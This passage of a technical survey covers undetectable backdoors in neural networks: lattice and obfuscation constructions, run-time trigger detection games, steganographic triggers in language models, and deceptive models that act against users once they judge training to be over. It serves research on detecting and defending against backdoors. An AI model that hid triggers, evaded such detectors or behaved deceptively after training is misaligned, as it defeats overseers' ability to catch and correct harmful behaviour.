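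The weights look honest because honest matrices already have vectors like z. There are 2ⁿ possible choices of z. If a row's product with a given z is within a small distance κ of zero, on a suitable scale, with probability about κ, then all m products are that small with probability about κᵐ. The expected number of such vectors is about 2ⁿκᵐ, which is at least one as long as κ is no smaller than about 2^(−n/m). The attacker knows a weakness that an honest matrix also has but that an honest trainer could not find. The attacker's procedure slightly favours matrices with more of these vectors, so most of the proof is devoted to showing that their number varies little between matrices.

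### How close the weights are and how strong the key is

Theorem 7, the paper's main result, has two parts. The first bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest difference in probability that the two can assign to any event. Leaving out logarithmic factors, this distance is at most of order

√(m/n).

The second part concerns backdoor strength. To calculate the strength, take the smallest output difference that an efficient adversary without the key can find between two different inputs. Divide it by the largest output difference that the key holder gets between x and x + z. If the ratio is above one, the key gives its holder a power that nobody else has. Under standard lattice assumptions, and again leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the strength is at least

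2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000, and a first layer that compresses it to 100 numbers has m = 100. Then n/m = 100, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. Dividing by √(nm) = 1,000 gives a strength of about 10²⁷/β. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, the key holder gets output differences of around 10⁻²⁹, while nobody else can efficiently find one much below 0.01.

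This advantage falls quickly with depth. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 can shrink distances by a factor of 100, so ten layers could reduce the guaranteed strength from 10²⁷ to 10⁷. With fourteen layers, the bound falls below one and guarantees nothing. Deeper networks therefore need a larger ratio n/m. Rounding also limits the advantage. Computers often store weights with about seven significant digits, so rounding errors in Az would be far larger than 10⁻²⁹, and the practical advantage would be much smaller than the formula predicts.

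The distance between the weight distributions is also larger than cryptographers usually accept. For n/m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa give a simple test that comes close to the limit, in which an observer adds up the squares of all the entries of A. In the example, the sum for an honest matrix averages about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. The average for a backdoored matrix is about 100 lower, because each row has almost no component along z. An observer using this test to guess whether one network has a backdoor would be right about 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

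No other test can do much better, however long it runs. But a client who bought many networks from the same supplier could add up the test results. With about 1,800 independently backdoored networks, the total would be three standard deviations below the total expected from networks without backdoors.

### A collision is not a harmful trigger

Adding the key z to an input x leaves the network's output nearly unchanged, whereas the key to a loan classifier's signature backdoor lets its holder choose the answer. If the catastrophe detector C depends only on the output of the model M, then M(x + z) is almost never catastrophic unless M(x) is catastrophic or very close to it. An attacker therefore could not use this backdoor to make a well-behaved model take a harmful action of the attacker's choice.

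Collisions can still cause harm when the network's output should change. Adding z changes each pixel by only 1, which nobody would see, but the key holder can also add 50z, which changes each pixel by 50 and still barely changes the output. A system that compares images by their numerical descriptions could therefore match a heavily altered picture to the original.

The key also has a benign use, which is to prove who trained the model. The trainer can reveal z, and anyone can check with two queries that the network gives nearly equal outputs for z and for an all-zero input. This identifies the trainer because nobody else could have found such a vector efficiently.

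### Whether the 2022 key gives its holder any advantage

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also criticise the 2022 backdoor in random Fourier features. They report that its strength is below one, so someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

In an honest network, the formula for the features gives a correlation of e^(−2π²r²) between a random feature's values on two inputs a distance r apart. At a distance of 1 this is about three in a billion, so changing a single coordinate by 1 gives features almost unrelated to the old ones. The new label is then likely to be close to a coin toss, and trying a few different coordinates should flip it. The backdoor key, by contrast, moves the input a distance of more than 2 and usually changes many coordinates.

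Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor key requires a far smaller change to an input than naturally occurring adversarial examples do, which they estimated to be about √d away. But the geometric theorems behind that estimate show only that a typical random input is at most about √d from an input with a different label. In a particular network, the nearest such input can be much closer.

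The backdoor remains undetectable under its assumption, but it is less useful against certifiers. An attack that works without the key must work almost equally well on honestly trained networks, or it would distinguish them from backdoored ones. Honest networks of this type are therefore not robust either, and a certifier could run the attack and correctly reject both kinds. To make a certifier that reads the weights issue false certificates, an attacker would need a white-box undetectable backdoor in a network that is robust when trained honestly.

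### How secure the assumptions are

The backdoors in random Fourier features and in deep networks both rely on lattice problems. One is to decide whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than some length or longer than a fixed multiple of it. Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that every efficient quantum algorithm fails to solve this problem for some lattices, or that the same is true of a related problem about finding several short vectors. "Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis," a 2024 opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, pointed out that decades of attacks with ordinary computers had failed but that researchers had put much less work into quantum attacks.

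In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices. These lattices have a repeating algebraic structure that makes cryptography faster, and several US standards for encryption and signatures use them. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, or roughly n^(log n) steps. For n = 1,024 that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than a typical polynomial-time algorithm would take but far fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ steps of an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ.

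The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the work. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new algorithm needs vastly more computation to attack the current standards than earlier methods did, and those were already far from feasible. The group expects the attack to improve soon. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also says that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

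The attack does not affect the two backdoors' assumptions, which concern unstructured lattices, because an algorithm for structured lattices solves only special cases of the general problem. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers all this meaningful evidence that systems based on them are secure. An attacker whose signature backdoor used a module-lattice scheme would have more reason to worry, but could switch to another scheme.

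A claim from August 2026 would have been more serious if correct. Daniel Simon, a cryptographer at Amazon Web Services, posted a draft of a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which earlier work had connected to unstructured lattices. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem against the approach and said they knew of no meaningful way around it, but did not claim that none exists. Simon revised the draft in October, but the theorem still stands.

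The ReLU backdoor relies on the planted clique conjecture, which is a weaker foundation than the lattice assumption. A quasi-polynomial algorithm can already solve the planted clique problem by checking every group of people slightly larger than any that would all be friends by chance. The conjecture is only that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. It also requires the problem to be hard on typical random networks, whereas the lattice assumption requires only that some cases be hard.

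If a hardness assumption failed, the consequences would depend on the backdoor. An efficient algorithm for continuous learning with errors would let a client detect the altered weights in a network with random Fourier features, and one for sparse PCA would do the same for the ReLU network. In the deep networks, the weights would still look almost like those of an honest network, because that part of Theorem 7 needs no hardness assumption. But the key's holder would lose their advantage, since other people could find collisions too. Finding a collision would not prove that anyone had planted it, because honest networks also contain collisions.

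## When a trigger can be caught as the network runs

A bank that cannot tell whether its classifier has a backdoor could still examine each loan application as it arrives and refuse to act on any that looks like a trigger. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* argues that this seems easier than extracting a trigger from the model, and may be enough. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can recognize a trigger when it arrives, if the backdoor is rare enough relative to the network's complexity. Their proof assumes that the trigger is random, which is reasonable as a rule in a game but doubtful for a deceptive model.

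### The game

An attacker and a defender play a game with a fixed class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all the classifiers that one network architecture can compute. The defender commits to a detection method, which the attacker knows. The game then has four moves.

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
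3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on random inputs from D it may disagree with probability at most ε.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender must say which.

The defender can read the whole function, knows ε, and can draw more inputs from D. The defender can win half the time by guessing. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

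The Alignment Research Center lets the attacker choose the clean model f to avoid relying on assumptions about what a clean model looks like, although in reality nobody chooses f to make the defender's job hard. It suggests applying the game to models with longer outputs by reading the output one bit at a time, perhaps ignoring bits that affect only the phrasing.

### Why the attacker cannot choose the trigger

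If the attacker chose the trigger, nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one. Suppose F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one 20-bit string and 0 on the other million or so, and that D is uniform. The attacker picks x* at random, then chooses an f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random string. The two functions disagree on just two strings, so the attack is allowed whenever ε is at least about two in a million.

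Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a function that singles out one random string, and an unrelated random string as the input, so no method can do better than guessing. The attacker has cheated by putting the oddity in f and then "inserting a backdoor" that removes it.

Under the real rules, the attacker must choose f before the referee draws x*. The trigger is almost certainly a string where f outputs 0, so f* has to output 1 there. The defender can win almost every time by raising the alarm whenever the function outputs 1.

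### How complexity limits the defender

For richer classes, the defender's chances depend on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if its functions can label the set's points with 0s and 1s in every possible way.

Functions on the number line that output 0 below some threshold and 1 above it have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points they can never label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. Straight-line boundaries in a plane have VC dimension 3, because they can separate the corners of a triangle in every way but cannot do this for any four points. The Alignment Research Center takes the VC dimension of neural networks to be similar to their number of parameters.

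Writing d for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence any defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. More precisely, some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, except that guessing always gives ½. As networks grow, a defender can therefore approach certainty exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

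This theorem implies that a rarer backdoor, though harder to find by testing, is easier to catch at run time. To change a function on very few inputs, the attacker has to replace it with one that is unusual for its class, and a defender can exploit that.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

The defender tries to work out what the original function would have answered on a given input. To do this, the defender draws a batch of inputs from D, labels them with the function under suspicion, and uses only those labels to predict the answer on the given input. If the prediction differs from the function's actual answer, that is a vote to raise the alarm. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and goes with the majority.

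Suppose the defender has received f* and x*. If a batch contains no input on which f and f* disagree, its labels are the same ones f would give, so the learner trains on an honest sample of f. Since the referee drew x* from D, x* is an ordinary test input, and standard learning theory limits how often the learner predicts f(x*) incorrectly. An attacker who chose x* could pick an input on which the learner does badly.

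The batches must therefore be large enough to learn from but small enough to miss the backdoor. A predictor by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth errs with probability at most d/m when it has m − 1 examples. Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), so that each batch has at most a one-in-five chance of including a disagreement. The batches are independent, so with enough of them, the ones that include a disagreement are very unlikely to change the result of the vote. Christiano and colleagues adapted the method from work by Steve Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data.

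Take a classifier with VC dimension 10⁶ and a backdoor with ε = 10⁻⁹. The numbers work out as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in each batch | about 1/(5ε) | 200 million |
| Chance that a batch includes a disagreement | at most mε | 20% |
| Predictor's error on an honest batch | at most d/m | 0.5% |
| Guaranteed chance of winning | 1 − 15dε | 98.5% |
| Limit on what any defender can guarantee | 1 − ½(d − 1)ε | 99.95% |

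With 2,000 batches, the chance that contaminated batches make at least a quarter of the votes wrong is below e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The defender then needs 400 billion labelled inputs to judge a single loan application, but could reuse the same batches for many applications.

To see where the limit of 99.95 percent comes from, suppose the attacker finds a million points that the class shatters. The attacker gives 999,999 of them probability 10⁻⁹ each, puts the remaining probability, about 99.9 percent, on the last point, and chooses f to have random labels on the rare points. If the trigger is a rare point, the attacker flips its label. The new function is still in the class, because the class can produce every labelling of these points, and its labels look just as random as before. The defender can only guess in these cases, which make up 0.1 percent of all cases.

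If this backdoor were a thousand times more common, with ε = 10⁻⁶, the same attack would leave the defender at almost exactly 50 percent. The guarantee from voting disappears at a smaller ε, about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the constants in the proof do not determine how well a defender can do between these two values.

A 98.5 percent chance of winning is also less useful when triggers are rare, because half of the inputs in the game are triggers. The proof allows up to 1 percent false alarms on honest inputs. If one loan application in a million is a trigger, the bank might reject 10,000 honest applications for each fraudulent one. The actual rate could be much lower, since this is a worst-case bound. The bound is also lower for rarer backdoors. With ε = 10⁻¹², the bank can use batches a thousand times larger, and the bound drops to one false alarm in 100,000 applications.

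### Looking at neighbouring functions instead

Relearning from scratch is not the only way to recover the normal answer. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender who picks a random function h close to the one under suspicion and raises the alarm if the two disagree on the input. The probability of picking h is proportional to

P(h) · e^(−m·distance),

where P is a prior distribution over the class and the distance is the probability that the two functions disagree on an input from D. Physicists call this form a Boltzmann distribution. With m = 10⁹, disagreeing on one input in a billion cuts a function's weight to 37 percent, while disagreeing on one in 100 million cuts it to less than 0.005 percent.

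Starting from f* instead of f changes the probability of picking any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), which is about 7.4 here. If functions near f rarely give the wrong answer on x*, functions near f* rarely do either, even though f* itself is wrong there. With a suitable prior, this method has confidence 1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))), which is worse than the confidence voting achieves only because of the logarithmic factor.

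This defender needs one draw instead of many rounds of learning, and could approximate that draw by adding random noise to the network's weights. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested a similar detector, which samples many sets of weights near the trained ones and records how the loss on a new input varies with the losses on a small set of trusted inputs. If the network processes the new input in the usual way, its loss tends to move with the trusted losses, but the loss on a triggered input moves more independently because the trigger sets off a separate mechanism.

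On a standard collection of backdoored image classifiers, the detector averaged 0.93 and the best competing method 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and doing nothing scores 0.5. Keenan and colleagues also trained a language model whose backdoor was optimised to fool detectors that read its internal activations. Their method separated triggered inputs from normal ones perfectly, while the best of four activation-based detectors ranked a random triggered input above a random normal one 91 percent of the time.

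These results are encouraging for detecting backdoors that come from ordinary training, but none of the tested backdoors used cryptography. The method also performed much worse when the attacker had poisoned only 0.1 percent of the training data, scoring 0.63 on images. It needs more computation than reading activations does, and it needs inputs that the network is known to process normally, not just to answer correctly.

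### Fast learning gives fast defence

The Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth predictor takes exponential time, so the theorem does not provide a practical defence. Some classes, however, have efficient learning algorithms. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an efficient algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a program that gives the right answer on nearly all inputs. The algorithm must work for every input distribution.

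Christiano and colleagues show that the voting argument still works when a defender replaces the slow predictor with such a learning algorithm. For 99 percent confidence, 922 votes are enough. The backdoor must be rare enough for each batch to contain the examples the learning algorithm needs, so the definition of efficient defence requires ε to be below one over some polynomial in the input length and 1/δ.

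The converse fails, because some classes are easy to defend but infeasible to learn. One example uses a table of random bits with a row for each n-bit key and a column for each n-bit input. Each key defines a function whose outputs are the bits in its row. Any two rows differ in about half their entries, so an attacker cannot find an f* that nearly always agrees with f, and the defender wins by never raising the alarm. A learner fails because the outputs look random, and finding the right row would mean searching through 2ⁿ keys.

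That defence works only because no backdoor is possible, so Christiano and colleagues extend the class. Each function may have one exception, an input on which it gives a different, stored answer. The attacker can plant a backdoor by making the trigger the exception. Learning the function is still infeasible, but the defender can detect the trigger by reading which input the exception applies to and comparing it with the input that has arrived.

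The proof uses a random oracle, an idealised hash function that returns a random bit for each new input. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary pseudorandom function would also work. They also ask whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth, which are infeasible to learn under the standard assumption that cube roots modulo a product of two primes are hard to compute. For general polynomial-size circuits, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists.

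### Reading a decision tree

Decision trees give a more natural example of defence that is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the leaf's depth, the number of different bits checked on the way to it.

The defender runs the tree once on the input and raises the alarm if the path is too long. Suppose every tree in the class has at most 1,000 leaves, the defender wants 99 percent confidence, and ε is below 10⁻¹⁰. The defender then raises the alarm at any leaf that random inputs reach with probability 1/100,000 or less, which means a leaf at a depth of at least 17. An honest tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so a random input causes a false alarm at most 1 percent of the time.

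The trigger x* is also a random input for the original tree f, so 99 percent of the time it reaches a leaf of f at depth 16 or less. Now consider all the inputs that end up at the same leaf as x* in f and also at the same leaf as x* in f*. The two trees disagree on every one of them, because they disagree on x* and each leaf has only one answer. To reach both leaves, an input has to match x* on at most

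depth in f + depth in f*

bits. The probability of a match is therefore at least 2 to the power of minus that sum, and the rules require it to be at most 10⁻¹⁰. The sum must then be at least 34. If the depth in f is at most 16, the depth in f* is at least 18, and the defender raises the alarm.

The defence runs the tree only on the input in question. Learning the tree would require many more evaluations, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that learns all polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples alone. Efficient algorithms do exist for learners who can choose which inputs to evaluate, as a defender with a copy of the tree can. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if, like this one, it exploits how the function computes its answer.

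Reading the tree also solves the estimation problem. If some leaves stand for catastrophic outputs, the failure probability on uniform inputs is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over those leaves, where k is each leaf's depth. A single planted leaf at depth 40 adds about one in a trillion. Anyone can calculate that from the tree, but it would take around a trillion random tests to notice.

Other kinds of program can hide a rare case more effectively. Christiano and colleagues describe an example that Thomas Read found using Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND and OR gates. The original formula is just

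xₙ AND xₙ₋₁.

A longer formula built from nested gates gives the same answer on every input except the trigger, in which every bit but the last is 1. With 40 bits, a random input has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being the trigger. Yet every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so a defender who watches individual gates for unusual activity sees none.

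Rewriting the formula exposes the backdoor. The longer formula is logically equivalent to

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁),

and the part in the first brackets is almost never true on random inputs. A mechanistic defence may therefore have to restructure a program before looking for rare events in it. The same difficulty faces anyone who estimates failure probabilities by tracking each gate separately, because the rare event here is a combination of individually common ones.

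### Deceptive models do not draw their triggers at random

Statistically, the theorem looks promising for deceptive alignment, because deception that survives training is likely to be rare enough for the theorem to apply. The Alignment Research Center points out that if ε were large compared with 1/d, a deceptive model would often misbehave during training, and training would correct it. With a VC dimension of one million and ten million training examples, a model that misbehaved once in a million inputs would be caught about ten times, while one that misbehaved once in a billion would have only a 1 percent chance of being caught at all. This argument assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

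Move two of the game does not fit a deceptive model, because the model's trigger is not drawn at random from the training distribution. The model acts when it concludes that training is over. Voting works because the relearned functions give the honest answer on x*, but if the same kind of training produced the deception, it could easily do so again. Suppose the defender retrains a model 2,000 times, and most of the new models also act against their users when they conclude that the year is 2032. They will then agree with the original model on a document from 2032, and the defender will not raise an alarm.

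The Alignment Research Center accepts both points and concludes that relearning seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy. It doubts that other ways of finding a more "normal" function would work much better, because goal-directed strategies may be deep and general enough that these methods would favour them. Christiano and colleagues consider sampling nearby functions somewhat more promising, but they put more hope in mechanistic defences. A defence that could identify the part of a model that detects the end of training might work however the trigger arose. So far they have few examples of such defences beyond the decision tree.

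Research on subliminal learning suggests another way relearning could fail. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model trained on number sequences from a "teacher" model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could spread in the same way. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in seven new tasks and notes that it persists even after every meaningful reference to the trait is filtered out.

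This does not contradict the theorem. If a deceptive model and a benign one gave identical answers on a whole batch, a student trained on that batch would turn out the same, so the hidden signal has to come from differences in the teacher's ordinary outputs, such as which numbers it tends to pick. The game's functions can almost never differ on ordinary inputs, but real language models can differ on most of them in ways nobody would count as a failure, including the differences in phrasing that the Alignment Research Center suggested ignoring. A defender who trains the new models on full text, instead of only on the bits that matter, could copy the deception along with the useful behaviour.

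How serious this is depends on the student. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student share a base model, which is also the cheapest way to relearn a large model. Using a different base model may not prevent it, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent evidence of transfer between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. However, Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues studied traits such as favourite animals and trees, which are much simpler than a plan to wait for the end of training. Researchers also disagree about the cause. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

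### Changing the rules

The Alignment Research Center proposes four variants of the game that might represent deceptive alignment better.

- The original function must come from training on a dataset, and the attacker may be allowed to alter some of the data.
- The attacker chooses the trigger, but it must satisfy a formal condition that is expensive to check.
- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
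- The defender can see the attacker's computations, much as a developer can watch a model being trained.

In the variant where the trigger takes a lot of work to verify, it might be evidence of the current date. A defender able to run the check would have a definition of the trigger but could not apply it to every input. The variant in which the defender sees the attacker's computations could help even against obfuscated backdoors, because those computations would reveal the attacker's secret key.

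Researchers have made the most progress on the dataset variant. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) defines a learning problem's memorisation capacity, roughly how much irrelevant data with arbitrary labels a learner can memorise without affecting its behaviour on normal inputs. In the work's model of data poisoning, this capacity determines whether a backdoor attack can succeed. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the data distribution as well as the class of functions. The work also proves that, under suitable assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is equivalent to finding and deleting the corrupted training examples.

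In the game's original rules, the attacker can pick any function in the class, including an obfuscated one. Kaneko points out that an attacker who poisons labels can install only rules that are efficient to learn. If the defender can obtain labelled triggers, the obstacle that makes general circuits indefensible therefore does not arise.

Kaneko tested how many labelled examples a defender needs to learn the trigger rule of a language model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains all of k secret strings. Defenders given correct labels needed about as many examples as the attacker had needed to install the rule. Kaneko then had the defender search the backdoored model for likely triggers with an existing method and label them by watching whether the model misbehaved. This worked equally well for one or two strings, but took roughly three times as many examples for three to eight. For ten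 strings, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

This result applies less well to deceptive alignment than to poisoning. Kaneko's theorem assumes that training includes examples from the distribution on which the backdoor must work, labeled to show which are triggers. A deceptive model could extrapolate from what it has learned about the world to a situation that never appeared in training, and then no set of labels would contain the rule it follows.

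## Hidden triggers built with program obfuscation

A defender can protect decision trees because anyone can read them, and learnable classes because a defender can work out the normal answer from examples. Boolean circuits, which combine input bits with AND, OR and NOT gates, may be neither readable nor learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of polynomial-size circuits. Their attacker changes a function's answer on a single input. In the run-time detection game, an efficient defender who has both the whole circuit and that input can do only negligibly better than guessing. The Alignment Research Center notes that circuits and neural networks are about equally expressive, so the result also applies to a rich enough class of networks.

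### A function with one answer cut out

The proof starts from a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key K to assign an output bit to every n-bit input. Someone who can query the function but lacks the key cannot efficiently tell its outputs from random bits.

A puncturable pseudorandom function has an additional operation that takes the key K and an input x* and returns a punctured key, which gives the right output everywhere except at x*. Even someone who has the punctured key and knows x* cannot efficiently tell the true output at x* from a fresh coin toss.

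The standard construction is a tree. A pseudorandom generator stretches one random seed into two, so starting from K and doubling n times gives 2ⁿ seeds, one for each input. Each bit of the input determines whether to go left or right at one level, and the output is one bit of the seed at the end of the path. Evaluating the function takes only n steps because it doesn't require computing the rest of the tree.

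Suppose inputs have three bits and the attacker wants to puncture the key at 101. The attacker discards K and keeps three seeds from the tree, which together give the outputs for every input except 101. One seed covers the four inputs that begin with 0, another covers 110 and 111, and the third covers 100. They reveal nothing useful about the seed for 101, because the two halves of the generator's output look like independent random strings. With 256-bit inputs, the punctured key would contain 256 seeds.

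This punctured key shows plainly which input is missing. An attacker who wants to use it in a backdoor therefore has to hide it.

### Changing the answer and hiding the change

The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function with a random key. After the referee draws the trigger x*, the attacker computes the correct output bit b = f(x*) and writes a new program. This program uses the punctured key on every input except x*, where it outputs the stored bit 1 − b. The attacker obfuscates it to get f*. Since f and f* differ only on x*, a uniformly random input reveals the difference with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

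Without obfuscation, anyone reading the new program could see that it compares its input with x*. Indistinguishability obfuscation does not directly solve this, because it is guaranteed to hide differences only between programs that behave identically, and f and f* do not. An obfuscator that revealed nothing beyond a program's outputs would make this easier, but Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no such obfuscator can work for every program.

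Christiano and colleagues get around the problem with an intermediate program, f̃. It has the same form as f*, with a punctured key and a special case for x*, but it stores the correct bit b. The special case therefore changes nothing. The proof compares four pairs that a defender might receive:

1. the original function f and a fresh random input x
2. the original function f and the trigger x*
3. the intermediate function f̃ and the trigger x*
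4. the backdoored function f* and the trigger x*

The game uses only the first and last pairs. No efficient defender can tell any pair from the next.

Replacing x with x* makes no difference at all, because x* is also a random input and the attacker chose f before seeing it.

Replacing f with f̃ changes the program but not its outputs. If the attacker pads the programs to the same length, the obfuscator's guarantee applies, even against someone who knows x*.

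Replacing f̃ with f* flips the stored bit. Suppose a defender raises the alarm with probability p on f̃ and q on f*. Someone with the punctured key could use this defender to test whether a given bit is the true output at x* or a coin toss, by writing the bit into the program, obfuscating the program and running the defender on it. With the true output, the alarm probability would be p. With a coin toss, it would be (p + q)/2, because the program would be f̃ half the time and f* the other half. The difference, |p − q|/2, must be negligible, because otherwise the test would break the puncturable function.

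The three steps together change the defender's probability of raising an alarm by only a negligible amount between the first pair and the fourth. Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument.

A defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time. With 256-bit inputs and circuits described by a trillion bits, the class has VC dimension at most 10¹², so by the voting defence's bound of 15dε, the chance of losing is at most about 10⁻⁶⁴. The circuit contains enough information to expose the trigger, but no efficient algorithm can extract that information.

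The theorem may not need obfuscation. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a private puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured keys hide which input is missing, might be enough. Cryptographers have built such functions from standard lattice assumptions.

### A wrong answer that does not look wrong

The proof works only because the outputs of the original function f are unpredictable. If f always returned 0, the defender could raise the alarm whenever the function being checked returned 1. But f returns 0 and 1 about equally often, and no efficient method can predict f(x*) from f's other outputs.

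This makes the theorem a poor model of failures that a catastrophe detector can recognise. A developer with a reliable detector C could run it on each proposed action and refuse the catastrophic ones, however well the attacker had hidden the trigger. The theorem better fits actions whose harm no trusted overseer can detect, such as submitting a subtly sabotaged engineering plan. An estimate of the failure probability that relies on C would also leave out these failures.

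A defender who had watched the attacker at work would win easily, by using the original key K to compute the correct answer.

### Backdoors in obfuscated classifiers

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues also use obfuscation, but their observer has to decide whether a network has a backdoor without being given a suspicious input. Goldwasser and colleagues had built backdoors that this kind of inspection can't detect only for small networks with random features, and Kalavasis and colleagues wanted a method that works with any training algorithm.

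This construction assumes that an honest contractor trains a network in the usual way, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest contractor does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient observer can tell the two finished networks apart, even by reading every weight.

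The key holder can bring the backdoored network's output arbitrarily close to a value the contractor chose in advance, while changing each number in the input by an arbitrarily small amount. The theorem requires a limit on how quickly the original network's output can change with its input, because rounding the inputs to a finite number of bits could otherwise change the network's behaviour too much.

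The proof uses the same basic idea as the one for f̃. The dishonest contractor's circuit stores a string r and checks whether part of the input is a seed that a pseudorandom generator stretches into r. The contractor made r from a secret seed, so the check can succeed. If r were a random string instead, the check would almost certainly never succeed, and the circuit would give the honest answer on every input. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit strings, the chance that any seed produces a random r is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

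Obfuscation makes this harmless circuit indistinguishable from the honest one, which has no check. The harmless circuit is also indistinguishable from the dishonest contractor's, because telling them apart would require telling the generator's output from a random string, which the generator's security rules out. The honest and dishonest circuits are therefore indistinguishable too.

Undetectability requires puzzles that are hard on average when drawn at random, and cryptographers believe that good pseudorandom generators provide them. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why not every hard puzzle could replace the generator, using the example of a logical formula whose solution opens the backdoor. Finding solutions to logical formulas is NP-hard, but that means only that no efficient algorithm is expected to solve every formula. For any particular formula, there is a trivial algorithm that has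 the solution written into it.

If the circuit checked only for the secret seed, anyone who saw one trigger could make others. The circuit therefore also checks for a digital signature on the rest of the input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable.

### Extending the result to language models

In the language-model version, the contractor delivers a program containing an honest model that answers ordinary prompts and a malicious one that takes over when a prompt contains the secret seed. Text has no low-order digits in which to store the seed, so Kalavasis and colleagues hide it using steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another. In their example, a word spelled normally stands for 0 and the same word with a common typo stands for 1.

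The theorem assumes a pair of functions, one that writes a secret code into any prompt and one that reads it back. It also assumes that one-way functions and program obfuscation exist. Under these assumptions, no efficient observer can distinguish the backdoored language model from the obfuscated honest one.

The formal definition requires only that the code can be recovered, not that the altered prompt keeps its meaning or looks ordinary, so a function that overwrote the end of every prompt with gibberish would qualify. The theorem shows that the weights can hide the backdoor, but whether someone monitoring prompts would notice a trigger depends on the steganography. The language-model version also leaves out signatures, because it is unclear which part of a text they should cover. Without signatures, anyone who recovered the seed from one prompt and knew how to write it into others could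 reuse it.

### What an honest seller would deliver

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa object that even the honest networks in this construction must contain obfuscated Boolean circuits. If honest sellers delivered ordinary trained networks instead, a bank would immediately notice an obfuscated one and could reject it without knowing whether it had a backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest companies have reasons to obfuscate their models, including protecting trade secrets and private training data. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code. If obfuscation took little computation, an AI company could let customers run a model on their own computers without revealing how it works.

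Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa call the construction far from practical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also describes indistinguishability obfuscation as impractical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical, and they ask whether rougher methods of obfuscation or weaker cryptographic tools could replace indistinguishability obfuscation. A company that wants to protect its model today can keep the weights on its own servers. Its customers then have only query access, which is not enough to detect the signature backdoor.

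The theorem about circuits has a similar limitation, because the attacker chooses an obfuscated program as the original function. This proof would not apply if the original function had to come from ordinary training. Whether the theorem matters for AI safety therefore depends on how much trained networks resemble obfuscated programs.

### Whether trained networks are obfuscated

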